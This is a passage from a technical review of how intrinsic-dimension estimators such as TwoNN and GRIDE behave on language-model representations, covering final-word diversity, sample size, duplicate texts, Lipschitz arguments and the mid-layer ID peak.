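The bottom row is the only one in which surface variety and sequence meaning move in opposite directions, and there linear dimension rises while ID falls, as Lee and colleagues say they should. The grammar makes this result stronger evidence than it would be with ordinary text. Each slot has its own word list, so anyone who knows the lists can put a shuffled sentence back in order. For example, "otter" can only be the animal and "fluffy" only its texture, although the two lists of occupations share a few words, such as "pilot". A shuffled sentence therefore still contains all 12 choices, plus an arbitrary word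 order. If ID only reflected the number of ways in which the input can vary, shuffling would raise it or leave it unchanged. Since ID falls, it must depend on what the model does with the words. Lee and colleagues identify this with composing a meaning, but using grammar or predicting likely continuations would also fit.

The middle row is weak evidence against a strict division between what the two measures track. Shuffled text has no sequence meaning at any coupling length, so an ID that tracked only sequence meaning would be the same for all four shuffled datasets. In the fully trained models, it still rises as c falls, though much less than in coherent text. Lee and colleagues suggest that shuffled text is too unlike the training corpus for the model to integrate its meaning, but that the model still preserves some surface complexity. Word meanings would explain the remaining differences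 equally well. Even after shuffling, the words in a sentence generated at c = 4 come from only 125,000 combinations, so there are fewer combinations of word meanings, as well as fewer strings, than at lower c.

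## The view that dimension reflects how the probe dataset was built

In ordinary text, representations of nouns have a much higher intrinsic dimension (ID) than representations of prepositions at almost every layer of a language model. This gap may reflect the number of different words sampled rather than more varied meanings among nouns, since the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 different words in each class and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher ID.

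They conclude that the original difference came from how the dataset was built, specifically from final-word diversity, the number of different words that end the texts in a probe dataset. If final-word diversity can reverse a comparison between nouns and prepositions, it could also distort other comparisons that researchers explain by meaning.

### Eleven datasets that differ in their final nouns

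To isolate final-word diversity, Osman and colleagues took four-sentence passages from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and cut each one off after a random word in the fourth sentence, so the model still reads three full sentences of context. They kept only final words that appeared at least 300 times and that a tagging program had labelled as nouns in at least 80% of their occurrences.

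Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 texts each from these passages. The number of different final nouns ranges from 1 to 10,000, and every noun in a dataset ends the same number of texts. In every dataset, the sentences before the noun come from all over the corpus. They measured ID with GRIDE, which compares the distances from a point to its (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours. They used six values of k from 16 to 512. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

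At every k, the datasets split into a low-ID group with few nouns and a high-ID group with many. ID rose with the number of nouns within the high group but fell with it within the low group. One dataset fell between the groups, with an ID near the low group's in the early layers that reached the high group's by the last layer. This in-between dataset contained fewer nouns at larger k.

The design has two weaknesses. Word frequency probably falls as diversity rises, because a noun that ends 10,000 texts must be very common, while a noun in the most diverse dataset needs to end only one. Osman and colleagues also repeated each measurement on four sets of texts, but all four used the same nouns, so the close agreement between the results does not show that other nouns would give the same ID. Still, neither weakness can explain why the boundary between the groups moves with k, because changing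 k does not change the texts or their vectors.

### Where the boundary falls

The position of the boundary follows from counting neighbours. Suppose a dataset has N texts and n different final words, each ending m = N/n texts. Suppose also that the representations of texts with the same final word are closer to one another than to any others. The representations then form one cluster of m points for each final word. Each point's nearest m − 1 neighbours share its final word, and all more distant neighbours have a different one.

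If k is smaller than m, both neighbours that GRIDE uses share the point's final word. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime, in which ID describes how the representation of a single word varies with its context. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must have a different final word, and once k/2 reaches m, the nearer one must too. This is the global regime, in which ID describes how the representations of different words are arranged.

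The change therefore begins at m = k. Substituting N/n for m gives

n = N/k

and the change is complete at n = 2N/k. Neither formula has a parameter to fit.

For example, with N = 10,000 and k = 128, the change begins at about 78 nouns and ends at about 156. GRIDE compares the 64th and 128th neighbours and gives these results for three of the datasets.

| Different nouns (n) | Texts per noun (m) | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Regime |
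|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun | local |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | different noun | in between |
| 250 | 40 | different noun | different noun | global |

With 250 nouns, only 39 other texts share a given text's final noun, so at least 89 of its 128 nearest neighbours, or 70%, must end on a different one. With m texts per noun and k neighbours, this minimum share is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero when k is below m.

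The same calculation puts exactly one of the eleven datasets between the regimes at each value of k. That dataset has 1,000 nouns at k = 16, then 500, 250, 100, 50 and 25 nouns as k doubles repeatedly to 512. This agrees with the single in-between curve that Osman and colleagues observed at each k. When they plotted ID against k/m, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided, and all of them rose around k/m = 1. The test is fairly coarse, though, because the ratios closest to 1 in these datasets are 0.8 and 1.28.

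The formula also explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions, which Osman and colleagues measured at k = 128. In the original samples, each noun ended about four texts on average and each preposition more than 200, so the ID of the nouns mostly described differences between words, while the ID of the prepositions mostly described differences between uses of one word. In the matched samples, each word ended 400 texts, so both classes were in the local regime. The matched result means that the uses of a single preposition vary in more directions than the uses of a single noun, not that prepositions as a class are more varied. Comparing whole classes would require both to be in the global regime, for instance with 43 words in each class and k = 512.

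### Why the effect changes direction

Counting neighbours shows where the regime changes, but it does not explain why more nouns should lower ID in the local regime and raise it in the global one. Osman and colleagues offer only conjectures about this. They suggest that in the local regime, fewer nouns put more points in each cluster, so the sample captures more of the ways context can alter a word's representation. In the global regime, the neighbours are different nouns, and each additional noun may add directions that the others lack.

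This second effect levels off. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of a text's neighbours end on a different noun with 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8% with 5,000. The two datasets have almost the same ID at every layer, which Osman and colleagues take as a sign that their samples are large enough for a stable estimate of the ID of nouns in general.

A known bias in the estimator could explain the local effect just as well. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tests GRIDE on 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes of 2 to 50 dimensions. The estimates are accurate over a wide range of k in 2 and 5 dimensions, but in higher dimensions they are too low and fall further as k grows.

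Each noun's cluster is in effect a small dataset of m points. A neighbourhood of k = 128 points is a tiny part of a cluster of 10,000 but more than half of a cluster of 200, where it reaches the sparse outer edge. ID would therefore fall as the number of nouns rises, even if the representations of every noun varied in the same number of directions. The estimate would also depend mainly on k/m, as it does in the data. Keeping k/m constant while changing the number of texts per noun could separate the two explanations.

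Between the regimes, an ID estimate is especially hard to interpret. The ball that reaches the k-th neighbour holds twice as many points as the one that reaches the (k/2)-th, so if density is constant and k is large, the estimate is roughly ln 2 / ln μ, where μ is the ratio of the two distances. In an invented example, distances of 10 and 10.5 give an ID of about 14. If the farther neighbour belongs to another word's cluster at a distance of 15, the ID drops to about 1.7. If both neighbours lie outside the cluster, at 15 and 15.3, it rises to about 35. A gap between clusters can therefore change the estimate even when the shape of each cluster stays the same.

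### Whether representations cluster by final word

The formula depends on the assumption that texts with the same final word form clusters. Osman and colleagues tested this by finding the m − 1 nearest neighbours of each text and calculating the share that had the same final noun. In the early and middle layers, this share was close to 1 in every dataset. It fell in the later layers, most of all in datasets with many nouns, where it reached about 0.2 to 0.4 by the end. Even this is far above the share expected by chance, which is about 1/n, or 0.0002 for 5,000 nouns.

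The decline means that neighbours with other final words must appear by n = N/k, though they can appear sooner where clusters overlap. This helps to explain why the in-between dataset's ID climbs in the later layers and forms a second, sharper peak. Osman and colleagues regard that peak as an artefact of the change of regime and warn against reading it as a stage in the model's processing.

They found the change of regime at the predicted point in seven other models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared when the final words were a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns, and when the maximum-likelihood estimator replaced GRIDE. The change of estimator adds the least evidence, because both estimators rely on the k nearest neighbours. The results from other models are more informative,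 because they suggest that clustering by final word is common. However, all the texts came from English Wikipedia, so the result might not hold for other languages or genres.

### What final-word diversity leaves intact

In most probe datasets, some final words are shared by more texts than others. If 5% of the texts in a natural sample of 10,000 end on "the", those 500 texts are in the local regime at k = 128. If only three texts end on a given word, those texts are in the global regime. A single ID for the whole sample combines both regimes.

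This applies to an influential finding by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, they studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that ID rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. They argue that the peak marks where a model first builds an abstract linguistic representation of its input, partly because representations begin to work well in tests of syntax and meaning at about that point.

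Their texts were 20-word sequences that could end anywhere, so the diversity of final words was uncontrolled. They also chose k by eye for each combination of model and corpus, looking for a range where the estimate was stable. For ordinary text, their choices correspond to 32 to 256 under the definition of k used here.

Osman and colleagues still found a mid-layer peak in both regimes and at every k they tried, so the peak does not depend on a particular mixture of final words. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues had already shown that halving or doubling k barely changed their curves. Final-word diversity is therefore a greater problem for comparing the heights of curves from different datasets than for describing the shape of a single curve.

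Lee and colleagues compare heights, but final-word diversity is the same in all four of their coherent datasets. Every coherent sentence ends with one of 50 occupations, so each occupation ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. TwoNN is GRIDE with k = 2, far below 200, so all four datasets are in the local regime. Something other than final-word diversity must therefore cause ID to rise as the coupling length c falls.

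The formula suggests that if the sentences cluster by final word, as the Wikipedia texts do, these TwoNN IDs measure specifically how much the representation of a word like "linguist" varies with the sentence before it. At c = 4, the final occupation also fixes the three words tied to it, which leaves 2,500 possible beginnings. At c = 1, there are vastly more. This is consistent with an explanation based on meaning and with one based on the variety of contexts. Shuffling, by contrast, also changes which words come last, so it does not hold final-word diversity constant.

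### How the number of texts affects the estimate

Osman and colleagues kept N at 10,000 throughout, but their formula implies that changing N can also change the regime. For example, with 100 final nouns and k = 128, a dataset of 5,000 texts has 50 per noun and is in the global regime. A dataset of 10,000 texts is in between, and one of 20,000 is in the local regime. Collecting more texts of the same kind can therefore change what the ID measures.

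N would affect the estimate even if there were no clusters. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, point out that the number of points needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension. On a regular grid, 10,000 points are a hundredth of a side apart in a square but more than half a side apart in a 20-dimensional cube. The estimators assume that density is constant between a point and its neighbours, which is unlikely at such distances. Denti and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed number of points, an estimate for high-dimensional data is best treated as a lower bound.

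The usual check is to repeat the estimate on samples of different sizes. Ruppik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Less is More* for the last layer of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used the vectors of all tokens, applied TwoNN separately to the region around each one, and averaged the results. The average soon stabilised as they increased the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 vectors, and they used 60,000 for their main experiments on natural language.

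This is reassuring about random variation, but less so about bias. The distance between neighbours scales as N^(−1/ID). When ID is 7, which is roughly typical of their data, ten times as many points reduce the distance by only 28%. When ID is 20, the reduction is 11%. The estimate from the larger sample therefore describes the cloud at nearly the same scale as the estimate from the smaller one, and may be wrong by nearly the same amount.

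*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* describes a more direct remedy called MiND_KL. For each candidate dimension, it generates random points in a ball of that dimension, then selects the dimension whose pattern of neighbour distances best matches the data's. Because each generated set has the same number of points as the data, the effect of a limited sample appears in both.

Lee and colleagues kept N constant, but the bias may still have altered the size of the differences they found. The bias is usually largest when the true ID is high, so it probably lowered their estimate for c = 1 more than their estimate for c = 4. If so, the real gap is larger than the 25 they report. Linear measures have their own sample-size bias.

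### Duplicate texts

Having equal numbers of texts does not guarantee equal numbers of distinct points. Lee and colleagues draw each part of a sentence at random, and at c = 4 there are only 125,000 possible sentences, so some occur more than once. A sample of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs of sentences, and each pair is identical with probability 1/125,000. The expected number of identical pairs is

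(10,000 × 9,999 / 2) / 125,000 ≈ 400

About 770 of the 10,000 sentences have at least one exact copy in the sample. If the thirteenth slot in the printed template varies independently, the number of identical pairs falls to about 8. The five-word sentences in the length experiment clearly have only three open slots, for a person, an action and an animal, so a sample of 10,000 again contains about 400 identical pairs.

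A model assigns identical vectors to identical texts, apart from possible rounding errors. The distance r₁ from a duplicated sentence to its nearest neighbour is therefore zero, and the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is infinite. If a sentence occurs three times, r₁ and r₂ are both zero and the ratio is undefined. The maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN divides by the sum of the ln μ values, so a single infinite ratio reduces the estimate for the whole dataset to zero.

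Lee and colleagues list scikit-dimension, an open-source library of dimension estimators, among their software. In *Source code for skdim.id._TwoNN*, the library's TwoNN function divides r₂ by r₁ without first removing duplicates. By default it then discards the largest 10% of the ratios and fits a line to the rest. In a sample of 10,000, this removes 1,000 ratios, including all 770 that are infinite or undefined. The function therefore returns a plausible number with no sign of a problem.

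That number is still too low. The line fit uses each ratio's rank divided by N, and N includes the duplicated sentences. About 770 extra points rank above the ordinary ratios and push them all into lower positions than they should have, which flattens the line. For idealised data with this many duplicates, the estimate is about 20% too low.

Other researchers avoid the problem. Ruppik and colleagues remove duplicate vectors as a separate step, and Cheng, Doimo and colleagues sampled only distinct sequences. The TwoNN function in dpaclustering's *Source code for Pipeline.twoNN* deletes repeated points before it looks for neighbours, at least when it receives the points themselves and not a table of distances. Lee and colleagues mention no such step in describing their sampling and estimator. The library code does not show whether they removed duplicates, because their own scripts could have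 done so before calling it. Lee and colleagues also describe a maximum-likelihood fit to all the points, whereas the library fits a line to 90% of them. Their estimates at c = 4 are well above zero, so they must either have removed any exact duplicates or used a method that tolerates them.

Duplicates cannot explain the main effect of coupling. If the ID at c = 4 is around 10, a 20% error is two or three dimensions, while the gap between c = 4 and c = 1 is 25. ID also differs between c = 2 and c = 1, even though both settings have almost no duplicates.

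The experiment on sentence length is more vulnerable to duplicate sentences, because it relies on the near-zero difference in ID between coherent and shuffled sentences of five words. Shuffling gives most identical sentences different word orders, which would leave fewer than ten identical pairs in a shuffled sample of 10,000. If Lee and colleagues did not remove duplicates, their ID estimate is too low for the coherent sentences and almost unaffected for the shuffled ones, so the true difference could be larger than the one they measured.

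## The view that the estimates do not measure dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) and GRIDE do not even roughly track the intrinsic dimension (ID) of a network's representations, and that the estimates seem instead to reflect how variance is spread across linear directions. If they are right, controlling for final words, sample size and duplicates would not make these estimates measure dimension. The estimated ID and the linear dimension d would both summarise the same linear structure, and the contrast between them would need an explanation other than meaning versus surface variety.

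### Estimates that run low

The estimators underestimate high dimensions, which is the least controversial part of Schulte and Rügamer's case. They drew 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension. For both TwoNN and the MLE, the underestimate grew steeply with the true dimension. For a 50-dimensional ball, the underestimate barely changed when they placed the ball in spaces with more coordinates, so the bias comes from the intrinsic dimension and not from D, the number of coordinates.

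Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that in high dimensions a point's neighbours take up a sizable part of the cloud of points. With 5,000 random points in a disk, a neighbourhood at the centre must reach 1.4% of the way to the edge to hold one point on average, compared with 84% in a 50-dimensional ball. Around most other points in the ball, a neighbourhood of that size extends past the edge into empty space, so the number of neighbours grows too slowly with distance and the estimate comes out low.

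The size of the error varies with the shape. Huang and colleagues ran ten estimators on 24 benchmark shapes. TwoNN had the second-lowest average error, at 11%, compared with 19% for the MLE. But 44% of TwoNN's individual estimates missed the true value by more than 10%.

Researchers usually respond by treating an estimate as a lower bound and interpreting only the differences between estimates. Schulte and Rügamer point out that this works only if a higher estimate reliably goes with a higher dimension, and their main argument is that it does not.

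### Why a layer cannot add dimension

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

In other words, f never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. Tripling every number is Lipschitz with L = 3, but taking square roots is not Lipschitz, because it stretches distances near zero without limit. For example, it moves 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundred times farther from zero, and this factor keeps growing as the numbers get smaller.

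The first premise is that the layers of a network are Lipschitz. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions all are, and so is any chain of them. For attention, it depends on the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, although it is when they are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this hardly matters in practice, because a finite set of inputs is always bounded. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the Lipschitz constant for bounded inputs grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so the premise holds for texts of limited length.

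The second premise is that a Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension, which is the quantity all three estimators aim at. Take a ball of radius ρ around x. Since f stretches distances at most L-fold, everything in that ball lands within Lρ of f(x). The larger ball around f(x) must then contain at least as large a share of the data:

P_out(Lρ) ≥ P_in(ρ)

Take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ). For small ρ this number is negative, which reverses the inequality:

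log P_out(Lρ) / log(Lρ) ≤ log P_in(ρ) / (log L + log ρ)

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and log L becomes negligible by comparison. The left side then becomes the dimension of the output, and the right side becomes the dimension of the input. A layer can therefore lower the dimension of its input, as when it flattens a sheet into a line, but cannot raise it.

The third premise is the observation that estimated ID rises across the early layers of language models, image classifiers and vision transformers. Since the true dimension cannot rise, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of it. The argument also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because pointwise dimension is local and the proof applies to each manifold separately. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimates rise even for pictures from a single category.

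The proof, however, concerns the limit as the radius goes to zero, and an estimator uses only the distances between actual points. For example, if 10,000 random points lie on a strip one unit long and a millionth of a unit wide, neighbours are about a ten-thousandth of a unit apart. That is a hundred times the strip's width, so TwoNN returns a dimension of about 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by a million, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN returns about 2. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension is 2 throughout, but the higher estimate reflects a real change, because the points now vary noticeably in a second direction.

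An estimate can therefore be a good guide to the number of directions that matter at the distance between neighbours, even if it is a poor guide to the limiting dimension. Schulte and Rügamer question the interpretation of the rise given by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, who wrote that ID depends on scale in almost every real-world system and chose GRIDE for that reason. The theorem does not contradict a claim about dimension at a stated scale.

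### Text as a set of isolated points

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer add a shorter argument that does not depend on Lipschitz functions. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of each length, and the set of all finite texts is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a list. The model turns each text into one vector per position and layer, so its possible representations are countable too. If a representation occurs with positive probability q, then the share P(r) of the data within distance r of it is at least q, however small r is. The ratio log P(r) / log r therefore goes to zero as r does, and the dimension is zero at every layer.

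They do not apply this argument to images, because one picture can change smoothly into another in a way that one word cannot. They regard the rounding of pixel values as a technical approximation to something continuous.

The argument is valid, but it gives the same dimension to all the sets whose differences are under dispute. The artificial grammar of Lee and colleagues can produce far more sentences at c = 1 than at c = 4, yet both sets have dimension zero, as do their shuffled versions. A finite set can still be usefully described as having a higher dimension. A sheet of paper is a finite collection of atoms, for example, but two numbers are enough to specify where a pencil touches it.

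Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection by asking only what the estimate would be "if those points had been sampled from a manifold". This is a fair answer to the argument from countability, but their question has no unique answer without a further assumption, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. The estimators add the assumption that density is constant near each point. An ID of 20 then means that the distances between neighbours have the ratios expected of random points in 20 dimensions.

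The reply does not answer the Lipschitz argument. If the points had come from a manifold, the layers could not have raised that manifold's dimension.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, raise a separate, empirical objection. They tested the manifold hypothesis on the starting vectors of individual tokens and rejected it for many of them, including "Georgia" and "Vladimir", each with a p-value below 0.001. They list rejections for Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. These vectors do not yet reflect any context, which limits what the finding implies about representations of whole texts. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MLE estimates are inflated for the starting vectors but well behaved from the first layer onward, with TwoNN peaking at about 19 to 22 in all six models studied. This is at best mild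 evidence that the later representations form a manifold, because an estimator can return a steady number for points that do not lie on one.

### Distances, lengths and the spread of variance

If the estimates do not follow dimension, something else must produce their regular rise and fall. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They fed each model 10,000 prompts from WikiText, kept the last token's vector at every layer, and averaged GRIDE estimates over six neighbourhood sizes from k = 2 to k = 64.

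The distances between neighbours grew through the layers of all three models. In the early layers, the first and second neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. For example, median distances of 10 and 11 to the first and second neighbours give a ratio of 1.10 and an ID of about 7. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the ID doubles to about 14. In later layers the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

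They then examined what might push the points apart. The number of coordinates is 4,096 at every layer of these models, so it could not be responsible. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, could not be responsible either, because it changed little between layers, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. The lengths of the vectors were a better match, because they grew in much the same pattern as the distances. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, found similar growth in seven language models, where lengths increased ten- to a hundredfold from the first layers to the last.

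Growth in length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Doubling every vector doubles every distance, so the neighbours at distances 10 and 11 move to 20 and 22, and the ratio is unchanged. The image classifiers also support this, since their vectors mostly get shorter with depth but their estimated ID still rises and then falls.

The expansion must therefore be uneven, and Schulte and Rügamer measured how uneven by computing an entropy from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the centred cloud. Dividing each by the total gives its share of the variance, pᵢ, and the entropy is

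S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy S is zero if all the variance lies along one direction and ln 50 if it is spread equally over 50 directions. Raising e to the power S converts it to a number of directions, a form of effective rank. Entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, a pattern Schulte and Rügamer call "strikingly similar" to that of ID. They found the same resemblance in vision transformers and image classifiers. They propose that ID estimates capture how variance is distributed over linear directions, and that entropy measures this more transparently.

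The evidence for this is that the curves have similar shapes, and many quantities could rise and then fall over the depth of a network. Entropy also does not determine ID. The hundred-coordinate curve described earlier has equal variance in 100 directions, like a round 100-dimensional cloud, but its ID is 1.

In at least one model, effective rank and the TwoNN estimate of ID do not change together. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports both after each of the 12 blocks of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Between the first and third blocks, effective rank falls from 40 to 10, while the ID hardly changes, from 4.6 to 4.5. Across all 12 blocks, the Spearman correlation between the two is 0.02. TabPFN does not process language, but the spectral account is supposed to describe neural networks in general.

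Schulte and Rügamer also suggest that a language model might spread its representations out because, to predict the next word, it adds each prompt's specific context to the last vector, which separates that prompt from others. Lee and colleagues believe ID detects something similar. Even if the rise in ID is really a spread of variance, the spread could still come from what the texts mean.

### Whether the theorem covers the last token

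The Lipschitz argument compares a layer's input with its output, so it applies only if the output is a function of the input. The last token's vector does not meet this condition because its value after a layer depends on the layer's input vectors at every position, as Schulte and Rügamer themselves describe.

When many texts end on the word "linguist", the last vector starts out identical in all of them in the three models studied, so the vectors form a single point. The first attention step then mixes in the earlier words, and the point spreads into a cloud. This violates no theorem, because the variation was already present at the other positions. In TabPFN, for example, the measured effective rank and TwoNN estimate are both zero before the model mixes in any features, and 40 and 4.6 after the first block.

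What the theorem does limit is the whole sequence. Write H₀ for the starting vectors of a text at all positions, Hₗ for its vectors after layer l, and hₗ for the last of these. Selecting the last vector is itself a Lipschitz operation, so

dim(hₗ) ≤ dim(Hₗ) ≤ dim(Hₗ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ dim(H₀)

This chain does not relate hₗ to hₗ₋₁. The last vector's dimension can increase from layer to layer as long as it stays below the total for the whole text, which is very large when the text is long.

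The contradiction that Schulte and Rügamer report therefore does not arise for language models measured at the last token, or for their vision transformers, where they also used a single token that gathers information from the rest. It does arise for the image classifiers, where they used each layer's complete output. They also propose that a sound estimator's values should never rise from one layer to the next, but on last-token vectors this test could reject an estimator that correctly measures a rise.

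The argument from countable sets applies to any function of a text, so it does not have this gap. It shows that the limiting dimension of the last vectors is zero, but a rising estimate could still be correct at the scale the estimator measures.

### Comparing two datasets at one layer

Lee and colleagues argue mainly from differences between datasets, such as coherent and shuffled sentences, at the same layer of the same model. The theorem caps each dataset's dimension at that of its own input, but does not determine which dataset's dimension should be higher. Even if Schulte and Rügamer were entirely right about layer profiles, including the mid-layer peak that others interpret as a sign of abstraction, that would not refute these comparisons.

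Their work still gives reason for caution. An estimator whose bias depends on the shape of a cloud could rank two datasets wrongly if their clouds differ in shape, and shuffling may well change the shape. For example, shuffled text might produce vectors with more uneven lengths than coherent text does. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of uneven lengths on simulated 70-dimensional clouds. The estimate from a method that combined distances with angles fell to 23, but the estimate from a method that used only distances, and corrected for sample size by comparison with simulated balls, stayed at 71. Uneven lengths alone are therefore unlikely to distort the estimates from a well-calibrated distance method, but Lee and colleagues used TwoNN without such calibration.

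Differences between datasets also appear to follow definite rules. Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer's criticism but still describe ID at a given scale as a meaningful geometric quantity. Their formula correctly predicted the number of final nouns at which estimates would change regime. The formula relies only on which texts are neighbours, so it would hold whether or not the representations form a manifold.

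### Shuffled text and the spectral account

Shuffling raises d but lowers ID. This is a problem for the view that ID estimates follow the spread of variance over straight directions, because ID would then be expected to rise with d.

The two results are compatible if shuffling both concentrates most of the variance in a few directions and spreads the rest thinly over many. In an invented example, one cloud of points has 40 directions that each hold 2.5% of the variance. A second cloud has five directions that hold 16% each and 200 more that hold 0.1% each.

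| Measure | First cloud | Second cloud |
|---|---|---|
| d at the 99% cutoff | 40 | 195 |
| Effective rank (e to the power S) | 40 | 17 |
| Participation ratio | 40 | 8 |

Linear dimension rises almost fivefold while effective rank falls by more than half. The three measures differ in how much weight they give to the many weak directions (the tail). The 99% cutoff gives them the most weight and the participation ratio the least, with entropy in between. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also compares effective rank with participation ratio and notes that they can diverge when the tail is heavy.

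Language models seem to have such a heavy tail, since the participation ratios that Lee and colleagues set aside left much of the variance unaccounted for. A heavy tail would also explain their results on model size if wider models add weak directions, which increase d, and leave the few strong directions mostly unchanged.

On this account, d and ID would change in opposite ways because they respond differently to weak and strong linear directions, so the result could be explained without contrasting linear and nonlinear structure. The account would still need to explain why shuffled text has fewer strong directions and more weak ones, and a loss of sequence meaning could be part of that explanation.

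If this account is right, the entropy of the eigenvalues should fall when the words are shuffled. Schulte and Rügamer measured entropy in language models only on ordinary WikiText prompts, and Lee and colleagues did not report it. If entropy instead rises with d while ID falls, ID must depend on something in the arrangement of neighbours that the eigenvalues do not capture.

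## The view that dimension tracks linguistic complexity more broadly

A broader view than the one Lee and colleagues propose is that ID reflects how much linguistic processing a text requires. This processing includes composing the meaning of the whole sequence, but also working out the grammar, connecting a verb to a distant subject, or choosing between two possible structures. Both views predict that shuffling lowers ID, since shuffling removes grammar and meaning together. But if ID reflects only sequence meaning, sentences that mean the same thing should have the same ID, whereas the broader view predicts a higher ID for those that are harder to process.

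### The peak in the middle layers

The broader view grew out of research on how intrinsic dimension (ID) changes across a model's layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured ID in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers, using text from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile. In four of the models, the phase of high ID begins at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. This difference is useful because any change in processing that really accompanies the peak should also come later in OPT.

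The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's representations to find out what the layer represents. Two tasks tested for surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 chosen words it contained. Accuracy on both mostly dropped before or during the peak in dimension. Three other tasks depended on grammar or meaning, and required the probe to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, whether two clauses were in the wrong order, and whether a noun or verb had been replaced with a random word of the same type. Accuracy on these tasks generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. So did the accuracy of simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. In OPT, both the peak and these changes in accuracy came later.

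Cheng, Doimo and colleagues also compared which texts are neighbours at different layers and in different models, using a measure called information imbalance. For each text, take its nearest neighbour in space A and find that neighbour's rank by distance in space B. With N texts,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B)

Δ is close to 0 when the two spaces have the same nearest neighbours (an average rank of 1) and about 1 when they are unrelated (an average rank of about N/2). Around the peak, Δ from the current layer to the first layer is high, so texts that are neighbours there were not close together in the first layer. Between models, low values of Δ cluster where the two peaks overlap. Models from different developers therefore group texts in similar ways near their peaks, which suggests that the grouping reflects the texts rather than the peculiarities of one model.

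This is good evidence that the layers near the peak represent abstract properties of a text, but weaker evidence that high ID makes this possible. Probe accuracy stays high after ID falls, so a model can hold the same information at a lower ID. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues accordingly describe the peak as the stage where the model extracts the information. They also note that Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found semantic information in the low-ID layers after the peak, though with different methods. The results also don't distinguish between the two views of ID, because accuracy levels off at about the same depth on the tests of grammar and the tests of meaning.

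*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) offers another interpretation. Joshi and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and found that, in most of them, ID peaked at about the layer where the model began to favour one answer confidently. The two interpretations are compatible, since a model that has finished analysing a question can begin to answer it. But they may concern different peaks, because Joshi and colleagues found the clearest peaks in the output of the feed-forward step, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, while Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured the residual stream.

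Brain recordings provide some independent support for the link between ID and abstraction. Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used each layer's representations to predict human brain activity and found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's ID and how well it predicted that activity. However, a later paper, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, reports that representations can gain semantic content without a rise in ID. Fine-tuning a speech model on brain responses raised both, but fine-tuning it to match Llama-3-8B's representations of the same speech raised only its semantic content.

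### Pairs of simpler and more complex sentences

Comparing sets of sentences at the same layer tests the broader view more directly. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues chose three contrasts that linguists already associate with differences in complexity. They measured ID with TwoNN in six models: Gemma-2-9b, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B.

| Contrast | Simpler sentence | More complex sentence |
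|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering | Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting |
| Clear and ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold |

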